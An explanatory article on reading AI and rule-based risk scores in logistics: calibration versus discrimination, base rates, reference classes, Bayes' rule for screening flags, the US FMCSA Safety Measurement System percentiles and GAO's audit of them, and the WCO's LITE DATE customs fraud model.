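# Using AI Risk Scores in Logistics Decisions: Calibration, Base Rates and the Limits of Automated Validation

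## What a risk score claims

A risk score is a number that a system assigns to a shipment, document or carrier to indicate how likely a specified bad event is. Customs services use these scores to choose which containers to open, freight brokers use them to decide which trucking companies to trust with a load, and shipping lines use them to hold back bookings that may conceal dangerous cargo. Some scores come from fixed rules or points tables that long predate current AI, and others come from machine-learning models that learn patterns from past cases.

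One of the newer systems screens sea freight for the Cargo Safety Program, run by the World Shipping Council, a trade association of container lines. This shared tool scans millions of bookings for keywords, trade patterns and other signs of risk, partly by machine learning. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI tool launched to detect misdeclared and dangerous goods in containers*, carriers review the alerts and send inspectors to the container where they see the need. Bookings that are not flagged go through without this review.

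A hypothetical carrier has 100,000 container bookings, of which 1,000 include undeclared dangerous goods. Its model flags 800 of those 1,000 and 5% of the other 99,000.

### Event, population and time span

"There is a 3% chance that this container holds undeclared dangerous goods" is a claim that inspectors could test by opening a thousand containers with the same score and counting how many hold such goods. "Risk 3" is not a claim until the vendor states which event the number refers to, among which cases, and over what period, because without those details no count could be evidence for or against it.

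A bare percentage can hide the same gap. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that at least a trace of rain will fall on 3 out of 10 days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose that reading. In the four European cities, the most popular reading was that it would rain for 30% of the time, and people there rated the meteorologists' meaning the least appropriate of the three options. The paper also describes a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five patients in every ten would have one, but many of them understood that 30–50% of their own sexual encounters would go wrong. In both cases, the speaker left out the reference class, the set of cases over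 which the percentage counts, and the listeners supplied their own.

In freight, the event that a risk score predicts is often hard to define. The international code for dangerous goods at sea exempts small lithium batteries from certain requirements if they meet conditions on testing, packaging and capacity, but it sets no limit on how many exempt batteries may share a container. PortNews' *Global liner group urges IMO to set lithium battery declaration threshold* gives the World Shipping Council's example: a container of about 4,200 laptops, which could store as much energy as three or four electric cars and still travel without dangerous-goods papers. A score for "undeclared dangerous goods" can rightly be low for that container because the shipper has broken no rule, but a score for "cargo that could feed a serious fire" should not be. A buyer concerned about fire could therefore be misled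 by the first score even when it is accurate.

In public inspection figures, both the event counted and the population sampled can differ widely from what a reader assumes. The Maritime Executive's *High Rate of Safety Deficiencies Found in Cargo Inspection Reports* says that seven countries reported 93,079 inspections for 2025, of which 9,645 (10.36%) found deficiencies. Most deficiencies do not involve hidden dangerous cargo. *IMO container inspections leave room for improvement* (Yarwood and Storrs-Fox, 2025) reports that in the 2024 returns, half of the deficiencies concerned placards (the hazard signs on the outside of the container) and 47% concerned poor stowage and securing. The inspected containers are also not typical of world trade, because inspectors concentrated on well-regulated export markets. Yarwood and Storrs-Fox think the global deficiency rate is probably a good deal higher.

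Some risk scores estimate whether something is already true, and others estimate whether it will happen within a given period. Whether a container holds undeclared fireworks is already settled when the score appears, but whether a trucking company will have a serious crash in the next twelve months is still open. *Risk Predictions*, a chapter from a medical textbook, compares diagnosis to finding out where a spinner's needle has stopped, and prediction to estimating where it will stop before it spins. An inspector can check a score for a container's contents the same afternoon, but checking a crash score means waiting until the period ends, and even the best crash score will get every case right only by luck. A crash score without a stated period is close to meaningless, since a 3% risk per trip is far higher than a 3% risk per decade.

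### One outcome and many

Suppose a container has a score of 3% and inspectors find undeclared fireworks inside. The score may still be sound, because a sound score of 3% means that about three in every hundred such containers would turn out like this one. A single inspection can disprove only a score of exactly 0% or 100%. The find is a little evidence against the score, since it would be thirty times as likely if the true figure were 90% rather than 3%. That is a good reason to check more cases, but it is too weak to justify discarding the score.

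*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) argues that the probability of a one-off event is unknowable. It compares two imaginary worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked half the days at random before time began, and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. The rainfall records of the two worlds would look the same, so no amount of data could tell an observer which world they lived in. Containers belong to the second kind of world, since each one either holds fireworks or does not from the moment its doors close. Data can still refute a model over a large group, if the model's average prediction for the group does not match the share of bad cases found in it.

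A risk estimate also depends on the choice of group. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next twelve months. Sam could be grouped with men of his age, smokers of his age, or smokers of his age who exercise, and each group has its own death rate. Adding detail does not obviously converge on Sam's "real" risk, because the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left in it. The same problem arises with a container, which can be grouped with other shipments by port, shipper or commodity description. Physicians have met this problem in practice, and *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) reviews cases in which valid methods assign very different risks to the same patient.

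Even so, the number is not arbitrary. Roth and colleagues prove that when two models disagree over many cases, the data can show that at least one of them is wrong. The test is to collect the cases where one model's score is well above the other's and measure what happens. If one vendor puts 4% on a set of 5,000 bookings and a rival puts 1% on the same set, the first score implies 200 bad bookings and the second 50, and a fair count will contradict at least one of them. The vendor whose score was wrong corrects its model on that set, and the comparison starts again. The procedure ends when the models agree, though Roth and colleagues note that agreement does not make them correct.

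A score of "3%" on a container summarises what happens with containers that look the same to the model. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) makes the corresponding point about fairness between groups of people: a score can mean the same thing on average in two groups without fixing the probability for any member of either. The score also depends on the information the model was given. If a clerk later learns that the shipper's address is a vacant lot, the 3% no longer describes that container.

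### Base rate, calibration and discrimination

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event occurs. A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so the event occurs in about 10% of the cases with a score of 10%. Discrimination is how well the score ranks cases in which the event occurs above those in which it doesn't, whatever scale it uses. A score can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or discriminate well but be poorly calibrated.

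*Risk Predictions* shows this with a made-up cancer and three made-up laboratories. The 300 patients are in three groups of 100, and the cancer returns in 33 patients in the first group, 17 in the second and 11 in the third. Each laboratory estimated the risks beforehand. With 100 patients per group, a risk estimate in percent is also the expected number of patients in that group whose cancer returns.

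| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total recurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 33 | 17 | 11 | 61 |
| AgnoSIA's estimate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60 expected |
| Bleakhaus's estimate | 50% | 35% | 20% | 105 expected |
| PolyANA's estimate | 25% | 10% | 5% | 40 expected |

AgnoSIA gives every patient the base rate. Its predicted total is almost exactly right, and about 20% of the patients it rates at 20% relapse, so it is calibrated. But it does not help a doctor decide which patients need chemotherapy. Similarly, a forecaster who gave every container booking the base rate would get the year's total right but would not help an inspector with time to open ten containers choose which ones. Bleakhaus and PolyANA do separate the patients, and both rank them in the same order. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case has a higher score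 than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Both laboratories reach 0.65. Yet Bleakhaus predicts far too many relapses and PolyANA too few, and the AUC does not detect these errors because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Real models with similar AUCs can also differ in calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models of heart-disease risk that other researchers had tested on 2 million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham a slightly better 0.776, but Framingham overstated the risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham 206. Anyone choosing by AUC alone would have picked Framingham. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, five models for deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot,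 usually in the leg) had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84, but one overestimated risk in parts of its range and another underestimated it.

A common cause of miscalibration is a change in base rate. Van Calster and colleagues note that a model developed where a disease is common may overestimate risk where it is rarer. A cargo model trained on data from a port with many false declarations could do the same at a port with few, though it might still rank shipments by risk just as well.

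Calibration across all cases can also hide errors that cancel out. Dawid imagines a place where it rains every second day and a forecaster who always announces 50%. The forecaster is calibrated over the year but badly wrong on the odd days, when it always rains. A freight score might likewise be too high for one trade route and too low for another and still be calibrated overall. For forecasts of continuous quantities, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes the aim as making predictions as sharp as possible subject to calibration. For a yes-or-no event, that means moving the scores away from the base rate, towards 0% and 100%, as far as the evidence allows.

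Oliveira (2026), in *Risk Scoring, Calibration, and Risk Decisions*, observes that ranking may be enough for a review queue, while decisions about sums of money require calibration. A port team that can open fifty containers a day needs the fifty most suspicious ones, and it hardly matters whether the top score is 9% or 90%. A carrier that accepts everything under 2%, or uses the score to price a surcharge, needs the percentages to be right. Neither ranking nor calibration alone determines the detection rate (the share of bad cases that the system flags) or the precision (the share of flags that are bad cases). Vendors tend to quote the AUC, so a buyer should ask specifically for calibration. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, reports that across medicine, studies of machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance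 measure.

### How small risks add up

Calibrated probabilities can be added to predict how many events will occur in a set of cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) bases its whole account of probability on the principle that the sum of the predictions should equal the number of events. For 500 shipments at 1% each, the sum predicts five events but doesn't identify which shipments will be affected.

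A manager who looks at shipments one at a time may never meet that five. Each has a 99% chance of going well, and approving each looks reasonable. If the shipments are independent, meaning that trouble with one does not change the odds for another, the chance that all 500 go well is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, which is about 0.7%. The chance of at least one bad event is the rest:

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

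If each shipment independently has a 1% risk of an incident, the chance of at least one incident is about 50% over 69 shipments and 99.3% over 500. The same arithmetic applies to world shipping. A fire on any one voyage is rare, but *Containership Fire Breaks Out Every 17 Days* (Schuler, 2026) reports one somewhere in the world about every 17 days, or roughly 21 a year.

Independence is a strong assumption in freight, where many shipments pass through the same few companies. Suppose all 500 shipments come through one forwarder, and there is a 10% chance that its office is using a faulty declaration template. If it is, a tenth of the shipments go wrong; otherwise none do. Each shipment still carries a 1% risk, and the expected number of bad events is still five. But the chance of at least one falls from 99.3% to about 10%, and if any shipments go wrong, about fifty do so together. A company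 with the staff and cash to handle five scattered incidents a year may not survive fifty in a month.

A shared cause also makes a good record weaker evidence. If each shipment had an independent 1% risk, a run of 500 clean shipments would be very unlikely, so seeing one would cast serious doubt on the 1%. But when the risk comes from the forwarder's template, which all the shipments share, the same run happens nine times in ten and the 1% could still be right. "Many similar cases" therefore has to mean many cases that could have gone wrong independently.

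### Probability, guarantee, safety margin and warranty

When a container passes screening with a 1% risk score, the score allows for one bad container in a hundred, so a single fire does not contradict it, though it would break a guarantee. The nearest thing to a guarantee in container shipping is the shipper's duty to declare dangerous goods accurately, and the World Shipping Council says that its screening tool does not replace that duty. Shippers remain responsible for a false declaration even if the software let the booking through.

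A safety margin is spare capacity, such as a lashing that holds twice the expected force or a schedule with a spare day. Its units are newtons or hours. A risk score of 3% includes no such margin, and the remaining 97% is not spare capacity. A carrier can add a margin separately, for example by stowing doubtful containers away from other cargo so that a fire destroys less if the score is too low.

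A vendor's warranty is a contract term that settles who owes what to whom if a stated condition fails. It shifts the cost of an error but does not make errors less common. A vendor can profitably warrant a score that it knows will miss cases, as long as its fees cover the claims. The exact terms therefore matter more than the word "warranty". A promise that the software will perform as its manual describes does not cover any particular container. A promise of a certain detection rate would be worth more if the two sides had also agreed how to count the bad cases that nobody found. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, the carrier bears nearly all of the loss from a ship fire, regardless of the accuracy the vendor advertised.

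## Find out what kind of number the score is

Suppliers sell at least five kinds of number under the names "risk" and "confidence", and a score of 80 means something different for each. The hypothetical carrier with 1,000 bad bookings among 100,000 shows how much these meanings differ.

### What an 80 can mean

An event probability of 80% means that about 80 of every 100 bookings with that score hold undeclared dangerous goods. Only this kind of number can go straight into a calculation of expected losses. A simple count can show that a score is not a calibrated probability. If 1,000 bookings in the whole set hold undeclared dangerous goods, a calibrated model can give 80% to at most 1,250 bookings, because 80% of 1,250 is 1,000. If a tool gives 5,000 bookings a score of 80, the score is either not a probability or a badly calibrated one. Even a well-calibrated probability does not measure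 how dangerous the goods are or what a fire would cost.

A percentile rank of 80 means that a booking scored higher than 80% of some comparison group, so about 20,000 of the 100,000 bookings will rank at 80 or above. At most 1,000 of those can be bad, so their average risk is at most 5%. If most of the dishonest shippers gave up and only 100 bad bookings remained, about 20,000 bookings would still rank at 80 or above. A percentile therefore can't show whether overall risk is rising or falling, and a shipper's rank can get worse only because other shippers improved.

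Many older systems, including the US customs score for targeting cargo, add up points for each rule that a shipment triggers. A shipment might score 80 because it has a first-time shipper (30 points), a vague cargo description (25) and a late change of consignee, the party due to receive the goods (25). A shipment with 80 points need not be twice as risky as one with 40, and the scale may not stop at 100. The rules may also count the same fact twice, for example by adding points for a first-time shipper and more for missing payment history, which first-time shippers usually lack. To turn points into a probability, someone has to count how often shipments with the same score turned out bad.

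An anomaly score measures how much a shipment differs from past ones. An 80 means "quite unusual" on a scale that the supplier chose, and unusual shipments are often harmless. A furniture maker's first export to Chile gets a high score, while a smuggler's shipment gets a low one if its booking copies the most ordinary booking on the route. Many anomaly detectors learn from past shipments without any record of which ones were bad, so they can't learn to tell harmful unusual shipments from harmless ones. They also treat a type of fraud as normal if it is common enough in the past data.

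A classifier assigns each item a label, and its confidence is the weight it gives that label. Suppose a document reader labels a cargo description "paint" with 80% confidence. The other 20% is spread over the remaining labels, most of which may be harmless, so it doesn't measure the risk of any particular hazard. If no label fits the actual cargo, the classifier still has to pick one, and may do so with high confidence. The confidence also applies to the document rather than the container, so a classifier can correctly give 99% confidence that a description refers to toys when the container is full of fireworks. The percentage that a language model writes beside its own answer is a different kind of number and needs its own test.

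### Which way the number points

When an address checker reports that it is "99% confident the address is valid", "valid" may only mean that the address matches an entry in a postal database. The remaining 1% refers to the address being invalid, so it can't be used as the risk of failed delivery. Deliveries also fail because the warehouse has closed for a holiday, the consignee refuses the goods or the truck can't get through the gate.

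Suppose a 99% score for address validity is perfectly calibrated and covers 10,000 deliveries. About 100 of the addresses are invalid, and 90 of those deliveries fail. If 4% of the other 9,900 fail for unrelated reasons, that adds 396 failures, for a total of 486, or nearly 5%. The failure rate could also be below 1% if drivers know the area well enough to find most of the badly written addresses and little else goes wrong. The 1% chance of an invalid address is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the chance of a failed delivery. It has even less to do with theft, because a thief who diverts a load needs a real address to receive it.

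Scales also run in opposite directions. A score of 100 might mark the worst carrier on one supplier's scale but the best on another's "trust score". A company that shows both on one screen and holds everything above 80 will stop some of its safest carriers. It can check each scale's direction by looking up a carrier with a known bad record and seeing whether the score is high or low.

### A percentile that people read as a crash risk

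The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US regulator of truck and bus companies, uses a score called the Safety Measurement System (SMS) to decide which companies to investigate. The score comes from a published formula, not AI, that adds up weighted points and turns the total into a percentile.

FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) sets out the steps. Inspectors, mostly state and local police, record violations at the roadside. FMCSA sorts these into categories such as Unsafe Driving, Hours-of-Service Compliance (the limits on driving time) and Vehicle Maintenance, and keeps a separate Crash Indicator for past crashes. For Unsafe Driving it then calculates:

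$$\text{measure} = \frac{\text{violations, weighted by severity and recency}}{\text{average number of vehicles} \times \text{utilization factor}}$$

Severity weights run from 1 to 10. Recent violations count for more, and those older than 24 months drop out. The utilization factor adjusts for how far the vehicles travel. In categories where violations are usually found during an inspection, such as Vehicle Maintenance, FMCSA divides by inspections instead of vehicles. It then groups carriers that have similar numbers of inspections, violations or crashes, and ranks the carriers in each group from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst. An ordinary freight carrier with enough data becomes a candidate for a warning letter or an investigation at 65 in Unsafe Driving and at 80 in Vehicle Maintenance.

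An 80 in Unsafe Driving therefore means that a carrier had more weighted violations for its size than about 80% of the carriers in its group. The ranking leaves out carriers whose measure is zero, so it does not compare a carrier with the whole industry. An 80 is not equally bad in every category, since FMCSA weights each category separately and warns against combining the weights. Some scores of 100 may result only from bad data. Since July 2025, FMCSA has excluded carriers with implausibly high Unsafe Driving measures from the ranking so that errors do not distort other carriers' ranks, and has automatically given the excluded carriers a score of 100.

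The percentile is not the probability of a crash, but people outside the agency have long used it to judge how safe a carrier is. GAO's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014), an audit for the US Congress by the Government Accountability Office, notes that the Department of Defense wrote SMS scores into its criteria for companies that haul munitions, and that insurers, shippers and brokers also used them. Industry representatives told the auditors that there was a lot of confusion about what the scores meant. FMCSA took freight carriers' percentiles off its public website after a 2015 law, but FreightWaves' *FMCSA balancing the scales for fleets challenging bad Safer data* (2026) describes shippers, brokers and insurers still checking a carrier's SMS percentiles before dealing with it. Anyone who quotes a freight carrier's percentile today must have got it from the carrier's own login or from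 a third party's recalculation, and it is worth asking which.

### GAO's test

GAO rebuilt the SMS calculation for nearly 315,000 US carriers. It scored them on their records from December 2007 to December 2009, then counted their crashes over the next eighteen months, about 120,000 in all. Because the crashes happened after the scoring period, this tested whether the scores could predict them.

GAO's auditors first tested whether violating a given regulation was associated with crashes. They could not tell for most regulations, because fewer than 1% of carriers had violated 593 of the roughly 750 they examined, which left too few cases to compare. Thirteen regulations had some association with crash risk in at least half of the tests, and only two had a substantial and reliable one in all of them. The weights of the other regulations in the formula therefore have little support from the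 crash records of individual carriers, though those regulations may still be relevant to safety.

GAO's other main objection was that most carriers are too small to score reliably. About two-thirds had fewer than four vehicles, and inspectors saw many of those vehicles only rarely. One more violation raises a carrier's violation rate twenty times as much with 5 inspections on record as with 100.

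When a carrier has had only a few inspections, its violation rate depends heavily on luck. Suppose that every carrier is equally careful, and that each inspection has a one-in-five chance of finding a violation. If 1,000 such carriers each have five inspections, about 58 will have violations in three or more, which makes them look at least three times as bad as they are. About 328 will have no violations at all. With 100 inspections each, almost no carrier would have a violation rate of zero or of 60% or more. A clean record from five inspections is therefore weak evidence that a carrier is safe, and a very bad record is only somewhat better evidence that it is dangerous.

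FMCSA requires a minimum amount of data. In Hours-of-Service Compliance, for example, it needs at least three inspections and one violation to calculate a score, and more violations before it acts on it. GAO found that rates generally become more precise at around 10 to 20 observations. It also found that, among scored carriers, those with fewer than 20 vehicles were more than three times as likely as larger ones to exceed the Unsafe Driving threshold, and nearly all those with a single vehicle exceeded it. FMCSA replied that this was expected, since a small carrier gets a score only after several instances of risky behaviour. That is a fair point, because three unsafe-driving violations are a lot for one truck. But the minimum also means that a one-truck company can go from having no score to being above the threshold after one more violation, however minor.

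To see the effect of more data, GAO tried a stricter method that scored only carriers with at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles, depending on the category, and dropped the peer groups. It then compared the carriers that each method labelled "high risk", which requires bad scores in several categories. The last row below is our calculation from GAO's crash counts and rates.

| | FMCSA's method | GAO's stricter method |
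|---|---|---|
| Carriers labelled high risk | 7,201 | 6,007 |
| Share of them that crashed within 18 months | 39.0% | 67.1% |
| Their crashes | 12,624 | 22,961 |
| Their share of all crashes | 10.5% | 19.1% |
| Crashes per 100 vehicles | 8.38 | 8.25 |
| Average vehicles per carrier (derived) | about 21 | about 46 |

GAO concluded that FMCSA could spend its time on more than 4,000 carriers that went on to have no crashes, and miss the chance to act on others that had many. But the stricter method scores only 14% of carriers, compared with 28% under FMCSA's method. Most carriers have no score under either method, and a missing score is not the same as a low one. Carriers without a score under FMCSA's method still had about 17,000 crashes, although they had fewer crashes per vehicle than carriers with a score.

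The categories also differed in how well they predicted crashes. Carriers above the threshold in Unsafe Driving had 7.1 crashes per 100 vehicles, against 3.6 for scored carriers below it. In Driver Fitness, which covers licences and medical certificates, carriers above the threshold had fewer crashes than those below it, at 2.9 against 3.9. On these figures, a broker who turned away carriers for a bad Driver Fitness score would have favoured the group with the higher crash rate.

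### Why most high-risk carriers did not crash

FMCSA did not accept GAO's main recommendation, which was to revise the method to account better for sparse data. GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2015) reports that the agency believed SMS already prioritised carriers well enough. As evidence, FMCSA still cites a 2014 test in which carriers over the threshold in at least one category had a future crash rate 79% higher than active carriers over the threshold in none.

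GAO's data support FMCSA on this point. All the carriers in the study together had about 3.4 crashes per 100 vehicles, so the high-risk group, at 8.38, crashed at nearly two and a half times the average rate. Yet 61% of the carriers in that group had no crash. Both findings are correct because one counts crashes per vehicle and the other counts carriers with at least one crash. If crashes are independent and every vehicle in a fleet has the same expected number of crashes, *r*, the chance that a fleet of *n* vehicles has at least one is

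$$1 - e^{-rn}$$

With the two crash rates from GAO's study, the formula gives these chances over eighteen months:

| Fleet size | At the average rate | At the high-risk rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vehicle | 3% | 8% |
| 20 vehicles | 49% | 81% |
| 50 vehicles | 82% | 98% |

A one-truck company with the high-risk crash rate has a 92% chance of having no crashes, while an average company with 50 trucks will probably have at least one. A group with many very small fleets can have a high crash rate per vehicle even though most of its members have no crashes.

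The same arithmetic weakens GAO's comparison. The carriers found by its stricter method had almost the same crash rate per vehicle as those on FMCSA's list, but more than twice as many vehicles each. Much of the rise from 39% to 67% could come from fleet size alone, without the method being any better at telling safe operators from unsafe ones. GAO's method is still more practical for an agency with few investigators, because carriers on its list averaged 3.8 crashes each, compared with 1.8 on FMCSA's. GAO notes that the amount of driving is a large part of a carrier's total risk.

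Unlike either agency, a shipper who needs one truck for one day wants to know how likely that truck is to crash that day. At the high-risk rate, a given vehicle has about a 1 in 6,500 chance per day of a reportable crash, meaning one in which someone is killed or injured or a vehicle has to be towed away. At the average rate, the chance is about 1 in 16,000. The difference matters to a company that books thousands of loads a year, but even the higher figure is far below the 80% or 90% that someone might read into the percentile.

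### The revision of SMS

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed SMS in 2017. Their first recommendation was that FMCSA develop a different kind of model, based on item response theory, rather than just adjust the weights. Examiners use such models to estimate a pupil's ability from right and wrong answers, allowing for how hard each question is. In trucking, the model would estimate a carrier's underlying safety from its violations. It can also give a margin of error for each carrier, which would be wide for a company with five inspections.

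FMCSA explored the idea but rejected it because the model was complex and failed to identify the right carriers for intervention, according to its *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024). The American Trucking Associations, an industry body, agreed that drivers and companies should be able to understand the method. The Truck Safety Coalition disagreed and wanted the model to run alongside SMS as an extra check.

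Instead, FMCSA approved changes to the existing formula in November 2024. It will merge 959 violations into 116 groups and replace the ten severity weights with two. Drug and alcohol violations will move into Unsafe Driving because they were too rare to identify dangerous carriers as a separate category. A new percentile calculation will replace the peer groups, so a carrier's rank will no longer jump when the carrier changes group. FMCSA reports that carriers prioritised under the new method had 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 5.00 nationally, and that their crash rate was 10% higher than that of carriers prioritised under the current method. The improvement is modest, and the new score will still be a percentile.

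The new version has been slow to arrive. Carriers have been able to preview their new results since 2023, but the methodology that FMCSA published in June 2026 still describes the old peer groups and ten weights, and FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* lists the overhaul among changes still to come. GAO believes the new method could address the problems it found, but it is keeping its 2014 recommendation open even though FMCSA has asked to close it. FMCSA did give way on a related point by withdrawing a proposal to use SMS data in deciding whether a carrier may operate, where an unreliable score could have put a company out of business.

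### What to ask the supplier

The buyer first needs to know which event the score refers to. "Carrier risk" could mean the risk of a crash, a stolen load, a late delivery or a lapsed insurance policy. If the score is a percentile, the buyer also needs to know the comparison group and what the supplier ranked. The US Safety Measurement System (SMS), for example, ranks carriers mostly on violations and counts crashes mainly in its Crash Indicator.

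The buyer should also ask what period the score covers. SMS uses the previous 24 months of records, and GAO checked it against crashes in the following 18 months, and both periods are much longer than a single trip.

A score also depends on whose data went into it. GAO pointed out that inspectors in some states cite certain violations more often than those in others, so a carrier's score depends partly on where it drives. More than half the carriers GAO studied had not reported their mileage. Records also contain errors. FreightWaves reports more than 71,000 requests in 2024 to correct FMCSA's crash and inspection data. A buyer looking at a score for one carrier or shipper should ask how many records it is based on and whether the screen shows a low score differently from missing data.

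A supplier should be able to say when it last tested the model and confirm that the test used cases the model had not been trained on. FMCSA's 79% figure dates from January 2014, and the list of violations has continued to change since then. An old test is better than none, but the buyer should treat it as evidence about the system at the time of the test.

Finally, the supplier should state the base rate in its test. A trial on 500 bad bookings and 500 good ones has a base rate of 50%, while the hypothetical carrier's is 1%. Probabilities learned from that trial will be far too high for the carrier's bookings unless the supplier has corrected them. Getting all these answers in writing is sensible, particularly for a broker who may have to defend a choice of carrier in court.

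## What a flag and a pass mean at a given base rate

The hypothetical carrier's model catches 80% of bad bookings and flags 5% of good ones. In a trial on 500 bad bookings and 500 good ones, it would raise 425 flags, and 400 of them (94%) would be correct. On the carrier's own bookings, where 1% are bad, only about 14% of the flags are correct. The model's error rates are the same in both cases, but good bookings make up a much larger share of the carrier's own bookings, so a larger share of the flags are false.

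### Four rates and their denominators

The carrier's 100,000 bookings fall into four groups:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared dangerous goods | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| No undeclared dangerous goods | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

The detection rate is the share of bad bookings that the model flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of good bookings that it flags, here 4,950 of 99,000, or 5%. Calculating either rate requires knowing what is in the containers, which nobody at the carrier knows when the model flags a booking.

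A clerk who sees only whether the model flagged or passed a booking wants to know how likely that booking is to be bad. For a flagged booking, this is the precision, the share of flagged bookings that are bad, which is 800 of 5,750, or 13.9%. For a passed booking, it is the miss rate among passes, the share of passed bookings that are bad, which is 200 of 94,250, or 0.21%.

These denominators are easy to confuse. The detection rate is a share of bad bookings and the false positive rate is a share of good ones, so neither is the share of flags that are right or wrong. In this example the detection rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 5%, but 86% of flags are false. "Miss rate" is ambiguous too, since it could mean the 20% of bad bookings that the model passes or the 0.21% of passed bookings that are bad. A supplier can truthfully advertise that 99.8% of passed bookings are clean, but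 99% of all bookings were clean before screening.

Inspectors who open the flagged containers will find undeclared dangerous goods in about one in seven, compared with one in a hundred if they chose at random. A flag is therefore a good reason to open a container, but about six in seven flags are false, so it is a poor reason to accuse the shipper. A pass lowers the risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 470, but 200 containers with undeclared dangerous goods still get through.

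### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the same results from the rates alone. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)} = \frac{0.80 \times 0.01}{0.80 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.008}{0.0575} \approx 13.9\%$$

The numerator is the share of all bookings that are both bad and flagged, and the denominator is the share that the model flags for any reason. Multiplying both by 100,000 gives back the 800 and the 5,750. For passes, the rule is

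$$\text{miss rate among passes} = \frac{(1-d)\,b}{(1-d)\,b + (1-f)(1-b)} = \frac{0.002}{0.9425} \approx 0.21\%$$

The rule is easier to apply mentally with odds. Before screening, the odds that a booking is bad are 1 to 99. A bad booking is sixteen times as likely to raise a flag as a good one (80% against 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds by sixteen, giving 16 to 99. That is a probability of 16 in 115, or 13.9% again. The factor of sixteen, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence from a flag, regardless of how common bad bookings are.

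If a second tool with the same error rates also flags the booking, and its errors are independent of the first tool's, the odds rise to 256 to 99 and the probability to 72%. But two tools that read the same vague cargo description will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second flag adds much less evidence, and running the same model twice on the same data adds none.

### The same model at other base rates

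If the detection rate and false positive rate stay fixed and only the base rate changes, 100,000 bookings produce these results:

| Base rate | True flags | False flags | Precision | Misses | Miss rate among passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% | 20 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 13.9% | 200 | 0.21% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64.0% | 2,000 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94.1% | 10,000 | 17.4% |

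As bad bookings become more common, a flag is more likely to be right and a pass is more likely to be wrong. If a carrier moves the model from a trade route with few bad bookings to one with many, it will see a larger share of flags confirmed. It may conclude that the model has improved, even though a larger share of the bookings the model passes are also bad.

The number of flags is a poor guide to the number of bad bookings. When the base rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, bad bookings increase tenfold, but flags rise only from 5,075 to 5,750, because most flags are false at both rates. A manager watching the daily alert count could easily miss the change.

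With these error rates, half the flags are correct when the base rate is about 5.9%, and most are false when it is lower. Catching more bad bookings would improve precision only a little. At a base rate of 1%, a model that caught all 1,000 would still have a precision of 16.8%. Halving the false positive rate to 2.5% would raise precision to 24.4%, but the model would still miss 200 bad bookings. Buyers should therefore ask about false positives first if they are unhappy about wasted inspections, and about the detection rate if they are worried about fires.

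The table assumes that bad bookings are equally easy to catch at every base rate, which may not hold in practice. If enforcement drives out the careless cheats and leaves the skilful ones, the base rate and the detection rate will both fall, and precision will be even lower than the table shows.

### How a useless system can be 95% accurate

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly. The carrier's model classifies 800 bad bookings and 94,050 good ones correctly, so its accuracy is 94.85%. A program that never flags anything would classify all 99,000 good bookings correctly and be 99% accurate, so judged by accuracy alone, the carrier should switch the model off. If 5% of bookings were bad, that program would be 95% accurate.

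The problem gets worse as the event gets rarer. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that detect financial fraud, includes a public file of 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. Approving every transaction would be 99.83% accurate but would stop no fraud, and the paper calls accuracy uninformative when fraud is that rare.

"95% accurate" can also mean different things. For the carrier's model, it could loosely describe the overall accuracy of 94.85% or the 95% of good bookings that the model passes. A reader may take it to mean that 95% of flags are right or that the model catches 95% of bad bookings, but both are false here. The simplest remedy is to ask the supplier for the four counts in the first table.

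### LITE DATE, a customs fraud model

In 2022, the World Customs Organization (WCO), an intergovernmental body, published LITE DATE, a machine-learning model that classifies customs declarations as illegal or legal. It uses XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. An earlier model, DATE, also predicted how much extra revenue an inspection would bring in, but customs services found it hard to run. LITE DATE was simplified so that it only classifies declarations and doesn't need a powerful graphics processor.

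The WCO's *An analytic model for fraud detection and advanced online course* (2022) reports a detection rate of 79.9% and a precision of 20.8%. The WCO expects the model to find about 80% of illegal declarations with a third of the inspections, and to raise the share of inspections that find something from 7% to 20.8%.

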